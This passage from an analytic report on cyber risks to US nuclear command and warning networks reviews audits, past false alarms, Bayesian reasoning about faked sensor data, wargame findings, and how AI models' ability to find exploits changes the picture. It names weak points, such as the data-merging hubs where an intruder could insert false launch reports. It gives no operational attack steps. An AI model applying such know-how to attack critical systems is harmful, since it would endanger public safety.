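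The defenders' failures matter more for a warning centre. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. In another test, intrusion-detection software correctly raised an alarm, but the operators had stopped paying attention to its warning light because it was always red. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found.

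GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them belonged to the nuclear forces. The manufacturers may also have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. On the other hand, the Pentagon had not tested every programme, and the testers mostly used simple tools. One test official warned against giving much weight to the speed of the break-ins, since a determined enemy can spend months or years trying. The tests are good evidence that basic security was poor across the Pentagon in the mid-2010s, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of breaking into the command network in 2026.

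One weapon kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could physically reach it. The same may well be true of a command network with no internet connection.

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) had described similar weaknesses five years earlier, after an 18-month study. In exercises, small Pentagon teams playing the enemy used tools anyone could download and disrupted the other side so badly that the organizers usually had to start again without the cyberattack. In 2017, according to GAO, the Pentagon's test office again reported that its testers consistently found mission-critical flaws.

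The Board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the bottom two mainly use publicly known flaws, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Those in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with parts before delivery. The Board put only a few countries at that level, including the United States, China and Russia.

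### What is public about the command network itself

The Defense Science Board's main finding about the nuclear forces was that the armed forces had not tested most of their systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack, although they regularly checked that the deterrent was reliable and ready. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles. The Board wanted Strategic Command to be responsible for ensuring that the command network, missiles, submarines and bombers would all work under such an attack.

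Without a test, officials who called the network secure in 2013 could not have known whether they were right, though the lack of a test doesn't show that the network would have failed.

The Board studied the subject again in 2017. James Miller, a former Pentagon policy chief who co-chaired the study, told the Senate that American nuclear, conventional and cyber forces had to keep working after the most advanced cyberattack, and that this was "not a simple task". According to Federal News Network, the Board also advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default". Inside Defense reports that in another study, on the systems a president would use to command in a national crisis, the Board expressed "deep concerns" about cyber and electronic attack. The Board's members had access to secret briefings, so their concern is some evidence that the networks are vulnerable,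 but the public accounts include no test results.

Later audits of the command network have mostly dealt with management. The Air Force owns 70 percent of the Pentagon's nuclear command systems. GAO examined the six most expensive and found that the service concentrated on short-term upkeep, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Air Force Faces Oversight, Acquisition Challenges on Nuclear C2 & Comms System* (Martin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GAO again found problems with how the Air Force oversees and buys this equipment. Poor upkeep can leave a known flaw unfixed for longer, but neither finding measures how hard the network would be to break into.

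In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced the *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026) to assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks in its high-risk command systems.

In 2018, NTI knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. The August 2025 Congressional Research Service primer discusses lawmakers' concern about cyberattacks on the command network but mentions no incident. The lack of public reports is only weak reassurance, because an intruder who wants to keep access tries to stay hidden, and a government that finds one has good reasons not to tell its enemies.

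*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) cites reports that Israel used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a Syrian nuclear facility. It also describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the United States planned to degrade Soviet nuclear and conventional command by electronic means. The Syrian case is the closest known precedent for disabling a warning system, although a regional air-defence network is a much easier target than NORAD.

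### The lost missiles in Wyoming

The best-known failure of the command network occurred in October 2010, when officers at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, a ninth of the American total at the time. The Air Force traced the fault to a badly fitted circuit card in an underground computer, not to hacking.

A squadron's five control centres can take over from one another, but the faulty card disrupted all five. An attacker who reached the same point in the network might have caused the same disruption. Officers who saw only that 50 missiles had disappeared from their screens could not have told at once whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

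The outage lasted about 45 minutes, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia. If it had coincided with an attack, the crews underground might not have been able to fire in time. But aircraft can also launch these missiles, and the outage did not affect the bombers, the submarines or the other missile squadrons. The incident is good evidence that one fault can cut off part of the force for long enough to matter, but little evidence that an attacker could cut off all of it.

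### Intrusions at the weapons agency

News stories about hackers and nuclear weapons often concern the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that designs and maintains warheads but doesn't transmit launch orders.

Two intrusions are well known. In December 2020 the Energy Department confirmed that malicious code hidden in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, had reached its business networks. It said the code had not affected the national security work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In July 2025 attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing program SharePoint to get into the department, including NNSA, and the department said only a very small number of systems were affected. Both times the attackers came in through ordinary commercial software, and there is no sign in either case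 of a route from there to the command network.

NNSA holds information that could help someone plan an attack on the weapons. GAO found gaps in how the agency and its contractors supervise subcontractors, which left NNSA with "little assurance" that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. The warheads themselves seem fairly safe for now. NNSA officials told GAO that current weapons are so old that they contain little vulnerable information technology, according to HSToday's *Nuclear weapons cybersecurity*. Newer warheads, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

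### Replacing old equipment

Old technology has protected parts of the command network. Until 2019, one Air Force system for sending messages to the nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Attackers could not reach the system over the internet, and hardly anyone outside the Air Force had the equipment to practise on.

Old equipment also breaks down, and the Pentagon is replacing much of it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running and modernizing the command network will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. The Congressional Research Service lists some of the larger requests for fiscal 2026.

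| Programme | Purpose | Request for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based missile warning and tracking | Detects launches and follows missiles in flight | $3.5 billion, plus an assumed $9.4 billion from a separate law |
| Survivable Airborne Operations Center | Replaces the Boeing 747 command aircraft, which date from the 1970s | $1.8 billion |
| Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Will eventually replace the current hardened communications satellites | $1.3 billion |
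| Aircraft that relay orders to submarines | Upgrades the present fleet and prepares its successor | $1.2 billion |

Each of these programmes introduces new software, and none is mainly a cybersecurity programme. Defence officials have also discussed linking nuclear and conventional command systems more closely and using commercial systems in future upgrades. Both steps would give an attacker more ways into the network, but they would also provide more routes for messages when others fail. The effect on security therefore depends on how the Pentagon builds them.

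The Defense Science Board suggested in 2013 that the Pentagon isolate a small part of its conventional forces and protect it extremely well, since it couldn't afford to protect everything to that standard. It gave the example of 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would have no other role and no connection to the rest. Applying the same approach to nuclear command would mean keeping at least one simple communication link from the president to the submarines separate from the new networks, even where a shared one would be cheaper.

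Designers can build security into new systems from the start, which GAO judged in 2018 to be easier and less expensive than adding it later. Modernization could therefore leave the network safer than it is now. But until about 2014 the Pentagon's buyers rarely asked for such protection, and GAO judged that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons whose designers had not adequately considered cyberattack.

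### Why the attack may be harder than it sounds

Attacking a command network takes more than getting into it. Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, writes that the difficulty of secretly entering and controlling such a network "cannot be overstated". The attacker needs lengthy reconnaissance, specialists in the enemy's particular equipment, and rehearsals, and must also work out how the enemy's staff would cope when their equipment malfunctioned. After that, the attacker needs a hidden channel out of the network to check that the code is still in place and to update it. The Stuxnet attack on a uranium enrichment plant in Iran took years of preparation, and an operational nuclear force should be harder to attack than that plant was.

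Beyza Unal, who co-wrote the Chatham House study that listed 13 places where an attacker could interfere, similarly judges in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018) that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take extraordinary capabilities that only states have. The attacker would need physical or virtual access to closed networks, perhaps through a supplier or an insider. She wrote that no state had yet carried out such an attack.

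Backups make an attack harder still, because an attacker who wants to stop a launch order has to disrupt land lines, satellites, aircraft and low-frequency radio, which use different equipment. Lindsay recommends this kind of variety, though he warns that it is expensive and gives the staff more information to process.

The attacker also can't be sure that a cyber operation will work. Engineers can test a missile on a range, but almost every cyber operation needs custom work for a single target, and testing it on the real network risks discovery. If the operation fails when it is needed, the enemy's weapons still work. Lindsay concludes that the most likely attackers are other nuclear powers, which have forces of their own to fall back on. He roughly estimates that the risk of nuclear escalation from rivals' cyber operations is high for North Korea, which has a small arsenal and faces the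 strongest cyber power; moderate for the United States, Russia and China; and low for Britain and France.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a cyberattack could prevent all retaliation. No sensible leader would start a nuclear war relying on code that has never run against its target. But a leader might still use such code to improve the odds in a war that already looked unavoidable. Lindsay describes cyber operations as most useful in combination with other forces.

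The difficulties attackers face are less reassuring when the danger is false data or loss of trust. An intruder who is only spying does not need the code to work at a particular minute. Even if the intrusion was clumsy, technicians who find the spy's software during a crisis may stop trusting a radar feed that nobody has altered.

Networks and weapons kept off the internet can still be breached. In 2008, malware spread to classified Pentagon networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military computer. GAO also points out that attackers could get into a weapon with no internet connection through its radio and radar receivers.

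Despite its criticism, the Defense Science Board expected nuclear deterrence to survive, because the few states that could mount a top-tier attack had a great deal to lose. The Board was also confident, as a second reason, that the United States could identify who had carried out an attack large enough to threaten the country's existence.

### What AI changes

Finding a new software flaw took a skilled person when those judgements were made, but in 2026 it often doesn't. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find and exploit flaws on its own. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on the company's scale of cybersecurity risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to restrict the model's strongest cybersecurity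 abilities to trusted testers at first.

Intelligence agencies jointly warned in June about AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

None of this evidence comes from a nuclear command network, so its relevance depends on which parts of an attack AI makes easier. AI makes it easier to find flaws, and it can help with reconnaissance by sorting through stolen documents for clues about how a network fits together. It helps much less with getting code onto a machine that has no outside connection, which may still require bribing a technician or tampering with a part. AI might let an attacker build a better imitation of the target to practise on, but the quality of the stolen information would limit how accurate the imitation could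 be.

AI should let attackers in the Board's bottom tiers find previously unknown flaws, which once took a middle-tier attacker. Attackers in the top tiers need money, patience and human agents, which a model doesn't supply. The Board's first reason for confidence therefore still holds for the most ambitious attacks, but it has become weaker for intrusions that merely spread doubt, because more groups can now attempt them. Some of these groups have little to lose, and having more capable suspects makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

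Defenders can use the same models, and they have a large advantage because they own the source code and can search it for weaknesses before the equipment enters service. In August, AI and technology companies published an open letter about this opportunity, which they called the "defenders' window". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their argument that AI is already helping to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. The signatories also expected AI-assisted attacks to become more numerous and complicated within months.

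AI might even help find planted flaws, which the Board thought prohibitively expensive to detect in complex systems. The Board's example was a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s, in which bugs inside 16 typewriters at American diplomatic missions transmitted every keystroke. The Americans learned of it only from a friendly intelligence service. A model can search millions of lines of code for anything out of place at little cost. Altered hardware would remain hard to find, because a model can't inspect the inside of a chip.

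Finding a flaw helps defenders only once it is fixed. Officials on one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. Some deployed equipment can be updated only when it returns to a particular location. If AI lets both sides discover the same flaw in the same week, an office network may get the fix within days, while a submarine or a missile field waits for months. So unless the armed forces learn to test updates faster, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders on the kind of equipment that nuclear forces use.

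### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI has also begun to expose weaknesses in the mathematics that protects messages. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The announcement, reproduced in part in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), followed private reports to the government from AI companies about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use.

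Three days later, Anthropic (2026) gave a few more details in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

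Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was after the week's announcements. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, points out that many people wrongly took the warnings to mean that current encryption was no longer safe. The NSA and two other government offices said the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

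The companies' statement does not mention nuclear systems or give any reason to think anyone can read or forge a nuclear order. The NSA's call applies to nuclear command because the legal category of "national security systems" includes military command and control. There is no public information on whether the command network uses any of the affected cryptography.

If it does, the location would matter. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The missile crews' sealed-card check need not depend on the kind of mathematics now in doubt. Sensor data and software updates are more likely to carry digital signatures, and an attacker who could forge a signature might pass off false data or a doctored update as genuine. A loss of secrecy would do harm more slowly. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Old test messages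 would be of little use to them, but maintenance records and network plans would help with the long reconnaissance that Lindsay describes.

The warning also came at an awkward point in the modernization programme. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA also wants operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated.

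The networks may have to switch cryptography more than once. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The method does not break the standards in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. A radio or satellite that the Pentagon buys now may stay in service for decades, so its designers need to make the cryptography replaceable.

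### What only classified tests could show

A serious test of the command network would give a skilled team months to prepare, the help of a pretended insider and the best available AI. The team would attack the whole chain from the satellites to the submarines, or as exact a copy as the Pentagon could build. Four results would matter most for the argument about automation:

- whether the team could insert a false launch after the software had merged the satellite and radar data;
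- whether any single flaw disabled both the main links and their backups;
- how long technicians took to restore one working route to the submarines;
- how long the intruders stayed inside before anyone noticed.

If technicians regularly restored a route within a few hours, the submarines could still retaliate, and an automated response would add little. The case for an automated response would be much stronger than it is now if a single flaw disabled every route for days. If the merging software accepted a false launch report, that would be a reason not to automate the merging step any further, regardless of how the links performed.

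The yearly cyber assessment that Congress requires may already include some of this testing. Officials have a reason to keep the flaws secret. They also have a reason to sound confident whatever the results, because an enemy who doubts the network may doubt the deterrent. But they could publish how many of the roughly 250 systems have been tested end to end against a top-tier attacker, and in which year, without revealing where the flaws are.

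## Whether a machine could tell a real attack from a faked one

To deceive a president, an intruder has to get false data into the warning network, and people or software have to accept it. No government has disclosed such a deception, so the closest evidence comes from accidents, especially the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet one of 1983. People recognized all three as false within minutes, but they relied on clues that an intruder might have removed.

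### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. Technicians had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The simulated attack was convincing, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes its pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile fields.

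*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the Pentagon's explanation of the false alarm. Some sensors sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD, so officers there could compare it with what NORAD was reporting. Within 60 seconds they saw that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A conference of senior officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft without him on board.

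Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that nobody had ordered the forces to a higher alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Both accounts could be true if the crews were following a standing routine.

The same comparison would probably expose a simulated attack that an intruder fed into the same computer, since the direct feeds would still show no attack. It would fail if the intruder had altered those feeds too. Operators could not have recognized the simulation by its appearance, because programmers had designed it to resemble a real attack, as a skilled intruder would.

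Investigators never established exactly what went wrong. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after four months of tests they could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. In a network under attack, the same finding would leave sabotage as a possible explanation.

Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Four months later, test data passed as real on two successive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one error to a radar computer that treated a simulated target as real, and the other to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors at once because a general was watching each test and, for the second, users had received 72 hours' notice, which an intruder would not give. NORAD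 then got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### 1980: zeros that turned into twos

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine missiles approaching the United States, and the number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that after 12 minutes the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed already, while NORAD's own warning screen never showed anything unusual.

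Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated false attack warnings for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared them replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so the test messages looked like warnings of a real attack.

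Officers noticed that the sensors had detected no missiles, and that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive from Russia.

A competent forger would have sent every command post the same plausible numbers in a sensible order, leaving only one of the three clues, that the sensors had reported no attack. The fault's location would also suit a forger, because it came after NORAD had finished its analysis, so the people best placed to judge the data never saw the false version. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing data.

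After the first alarm, NORAD installed a program to block false data of this kind, but it did not stop the error when it recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that engineers had been unable to make the suspect 46-cent chip fail again in tests.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting a Soviet attack, and was a minute from ringing him when another call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, following a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the call.

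### 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he had three reasons to doubt the reports: a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing.

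When Petrov made his decision, he could not rule out an attack from the empty radar screens, because the radars could have detected real missiles only some minutes later. He put the odds at 50-50, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). DePastino, writing for a veterans' group, says that Petrov decided after five minutes and waited another 15 to find out whether he was right. Those timings are less well documented than the American ones.

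The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that their designers had aimed them at the edge of the Earth instead of straight down, so that fewer natural events would resemble missiles.

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles. That reasoning would not have exposed a deliberate fake, because a forger could show hundreds. A real attacker who knew that the other side dismissed small attacks might even exploit this by sending only five missiles at command centres. The radars would have exposed a forger who controlled only the satellite data, but not until the time when real missiles would have come into view.

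### How far to trust two sensors

The accidents suggest that comparing independent sources is the best protection, but an intruder can weaken it, and an example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any hour of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. A satellite and a radar, working independently, each detect a real attack 99 percent of the time and give a false alarm once in 1,000 hours.

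If only the satellite's alarm is known, the chance of a real attack is about 9 percent, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks. If both sensors sound the alarm, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

(0.0001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99² + 0.9999 × 0.001²) = 0.99

An attack is now 99 percent likely. The table shows how often each outcome would occur in a million such hours if an intruder could fake both alarms where the two data streams merge.

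| Chance per hour that an intruder fakes both alarms | Double alarms from real attacks | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |

The sensors are equally good in the top and bottom rows. Adding more would not help if their data passed through the same merging point. With three sensors, accidents alone would almost never cause a false alarm on all three, but the 100 fakes would remain, and the chance that a triple alarm meant a real attack would still be 49 percent.

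These figures depend heavily on the political situation. In a calm hour, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 10 million, a double alarm would be only 9 percent likely to be real, even without an intruder. The assumed false-alarm rate is at least plausible. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or one every 112 hours. They list only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that led to a more senior conference, or less than one every 3,000 hours.

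The weakest assumption is the intruder's hourly chance of success. A chip fails at random, while an intruder can wait for the hour when a false attack would be most believable. An attacker could also exploit doubt by letting the victim discover a crude fake before launching a real attack. Officers who had put the risk of a fake at 1 in 10,000 might then raise it to 1 in 1,000, and they would judge the genuine alarm that followed only 9 percent likely to be real. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980 when they asked whether the duty officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come before it.

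### The third check and the clock

A third check can resolve the doubt if it doesn't use the compromised path. An officer might telephone a radar site on a separate line and ask whether its crew can see an attack on their own equipment. If this check is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is an attack, a "yes" raises the chance of a real attack from 49 to 99 percent and a "no" lowers it to 1 percent. From the 9 percent in the last row, a "yes" raises it only to 91 percent.

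Faster processing doesn't change these percentages. If software merges the data in two seconds instead of two minutes, the president still faces a 49 percent chance that the attack is real, but there are almost two more minutes for the third check.

Those minutes matter because the check must leave time for the briefing and the decision. In a 30-minute attack, radar data arrive around minute 10 and the order to launch the land-based missiles is due by about minute 27. A six-minute check, about as long as the 1979 conference took, would finish around minute 16 and leave about 11 minutes. If a missile took only 15 minutes to arrive, the order would be due by minute 12. If radar detected that missile at minute 4, a six-minute check would leave two minutes and an eight-minute check would leave none.

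If time runs out at 49 percent, a president who must launch at once or do nothing runs nearly equal risks of disaster either way. Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander who has watched many exercises, expects presidents to be uncertain in those minutes (*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, 2019). His "decide under attack" option would give the third check hours instead of minutes.

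### Silence as a trigger

Some automated responses would treat a loss of contact with leaders as a sign of attack. Such a loss is much weaker evidence than a double alarm. If the chance of attack in any hour is still 1 in 10,000, and attacks cut communications half the time, attacks would cause 50 losses of contact in a million hours. If other causes cut communications once in 1,000 hours, they would cause about 1,000. Only about 5 percent of the losses would therefore come from attacks.

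Cyberattack makes this worse, because the more a state has to worry about its links, the less it can infer from losing them. If hackers in a crisis cut the links once in 100 hours without any nuclear attack, they would add 10,000 silences in a million hours, and the chance that silence meant a nuclear attack would fall below half a percent.

Further conditions can raise the figure considerably:

- **A waiting period.** If nine out of ten ordinary faults end within an hour but the damage from an attack lasts, waiting an hour leaves 50 attacks and 100 faults. Silence then means an attack 33 percent of the time.
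- **Detected explosions.** Suppose instead that detectors register a nuclear explosion in 90 percent of the attacks that cut communications, and report one falsely once in 10,000 hours. Silence together with a reported explosion then means an attack more than 99 percent of the time.

The Soviet system, Perimeter, combined both conditions. But the second figure assumes that the silence and the false explosion signal have separate causes. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour that an intruder would both cut the links and fake the explosion signal, that figure would drop to 31 percent. It would be harder to fake signals from light, ground-motion and air-pressure detectors together, provided the signals did not all run through one computer.

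Each added condition also makes the system more likely to miss an attack. If it required three separate signs of an explosion, and each appeared in 90 percent of attacks, it would miss about 14 of the 50 attacks that cut communications. An attacker who could disable any one detector would prevent the response.

### Many sensors, few hubs

In the worked example, the intruder is at the point where data merge. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) gives reasons to expect trouble there. Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford, applies network theory, the study of how connected points behave as a whole, to nuclear forces. A network with many small points and many routes between them keeps working after losing a good number of points. A network that depends on a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but it can fail after losing only one or two hubs.

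In the past, missile warning depended on a few satellites, so losing one could be devastating. Schneider argues that modern networks use many more sensors. To disable or corrupt a large share of them, an attacker would need a different way into each type, and software could compare the sensors' readings and discard any that don't fit. She allows for exceptions where only one type of sensor can detect a particular launch, or where many sensors come from the same supplier.

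The centres that process this data have become larger and fewer. An attacker has three main ways to interfere with one. He can disrupt its electricity or cooling, but backups should soon restore them. He can attack the links in and out, which often requires physical access. Or he can insert or alter data while everything appears to work. Schneider considers the last of these the most dangerous, partly because operators who don't understand the algorithms may stop trusting anything on their screens after even a small manipulation.

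She also expects a network's design to affect how a nuclear war might start. In her hypotheses, she distinguishes deliberate use from inadvertent use, in which a conventional war escalates in a way nobody planned, and from accidental use, in which nobody chooses to use nuclear weapons.

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small points, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest risk of inadvertent use | Highest risk of accidental use |
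| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest risk of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but slowest and most expensive |

Adding sensors does not by itself make a network safe. A large shared network is hard to destroy, but people may misread a fault in it because the network is also hard to understand.

Schneider's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of how real warning networks fail. It also fits the planned American network better than the present one, which still has only five radar sites for tracking incoming missiles. Her exception for a single kind of sensor may usually apply to a land-based missile in its first minutes, before any radar can detect it.

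The 1980 false alarm nevertheless supports her main point. The fault was in the equipment that sent out the hub's results, so more satellites would not have prevented it. SAC and the Pentagon could recognize the error because some sensor data reached them without going through NORAD. A state that merges all its sensor data in one place to save time may lose that check. Schneider recommends building several overlapping hubs or, more cheaply, defending the existing ones better. She considers the cheaper option risky because it is hard to prove that the defenses will work.

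### When AI would catch a fake

AI would help most if it received the raw data from each sensor over separate routes and compared them with the merged picture. A real missile's flight is governed by physics, so if a satellite sees it rise from a certain place, a radar should pick it up at a predictable time, height and speed. Software could check thousands of such details in seconds, far more than a duty team could, and a forger would have to get all of them right in every feed.

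Detecting some false alarms doesn't require AI. A simple program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its own calculations would have caught the random twos that a faulty chip put into its missile counts in 1980, and NORAD added such a program afterward. For the reflected sunlight that set off the Soviet false alarm in 1983, a machine learning system might do better than fixed rules because it could learn where and when reflections tend to occur. But it would need records from many seasons, which the Soviets didn't have because their satellite system was new.

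An AI model would make the same error as the officers if it received only the merged data. If the third check in the worked example were a model that used the same corrupted data as the officers, it would confirm 99 percent of the real attacks and 99 percent of the fakes, so the chance of a real attack would stay at 49 percent. Officers who thought the model was an independent check would believe the chance had risen to 99 percent.

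The simulated attack of 1979 would be especially hard for a model trained largely on simulations to classify correctly, because a simulation that leaked into the warning system would closely resemble the training data and could get a very high score. An intruder who stole that data could build a fake attack to match it. Officers would find it hard to tell whether a high score came from evidence of a real attack or only from resemblance to the training data.

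No model can learn from past attacks how likely a fake is, because there are no known examples. Yet raising the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 cut the calculated probability that the attack was real from 49 percent to 9 percent. People who know what intruders have been doing in the network have to make that estimate, and a confidence score that leaves it out will be too high whenever an intruder is present.

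SAC's remedy in 1980 was to have a person compare the warning data, which took a little time. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. The new instructions usually required him to compare NORAD's data with the data he received directly from the sensors before alerting them.

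## How people behave when their network may be compromised or a machine advises them

A duty officer can compare two sets of warning data in a minute or two, but this helps only if he does it and believes what he finds. To study how people behave in such situations, some researchers have put teams of players in charge of an invented country whose command network is open to attack. Others have given people an identification task and an adviser, human or machine, that is sometimes wrong.

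### A wargame with four kinds of team

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a wargame they ran with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. Each team of four to six players formed the cabinet of Our State and chose roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. Our State and its neighbour, Other State, were equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

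Most teams faced two crises, while 20 played only the milder border crisis. In the border crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a disputed region of Our State, takes over the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including "the nuclear option". In the invasion crisis, Other State has invaded Our State, is mobilizing its nuclear forces and is considering using them first.

The organizers randomly varied whether a team had an exploit, meaning a way to break into Other State's command network, and whether its own network had a vulnerability of the same kind. They described both in nearly the same words, saying that the attack would probably succeed, would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and would be hard to trace at first. Teams with a vulnerability also learned that it was unclear how to fix it.

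In each crisis, the team wrote a plan and marked the actions it would take on a list of 16. Each player then answered a survey. There was no opposing team, and nobody told the players how their plan had turned out.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, border crisis | Nuclear alert, invasion | Cyberattack on enemy command network, invasion | Nuclear use, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | Almost 90% | 82% | 21% |
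| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | Almost 90% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Lowest of the four | Just over 30%, both groups without an exploit combined | None |
| Neither | 28% | Not reported | As above | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the border crisis. In the invasion, 9 percent did, and every one of them had an exploit.

The article gives no significance tests, so these estimates are rough. About 95 teams played the invasion, so 9 percent is eight or nine teams. If about half of the 95 had an exploit, the chance that all the teams using nuclear weapons would fall in that half by luck is under 1 percent. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is only a few teams and could easily be luck. The gap in alerts during the border crisis could also be luck, since it would arise by chance about one time in five with groups of this size.

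### Vulnerable teams held back, then gave authority away

In the game, no team's plan connected a decision to use nuclear weapons with fear for its own network. This contradicts the common prediction that a state which fears losing control of its nuclear weapons will use them while it still can. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 percent said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons in the border crisis, and 48 percent said so in the invasion.

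These teams held back partly because they suspected their weapons would not work. One player explained that the team "thought NC3 might be compromised", and another doubted whether the country's nuclear deterrent was real. The enemy's exploit had therefore weakened the deterrent before anyone used it, which is what advocates of an automated response worry about.

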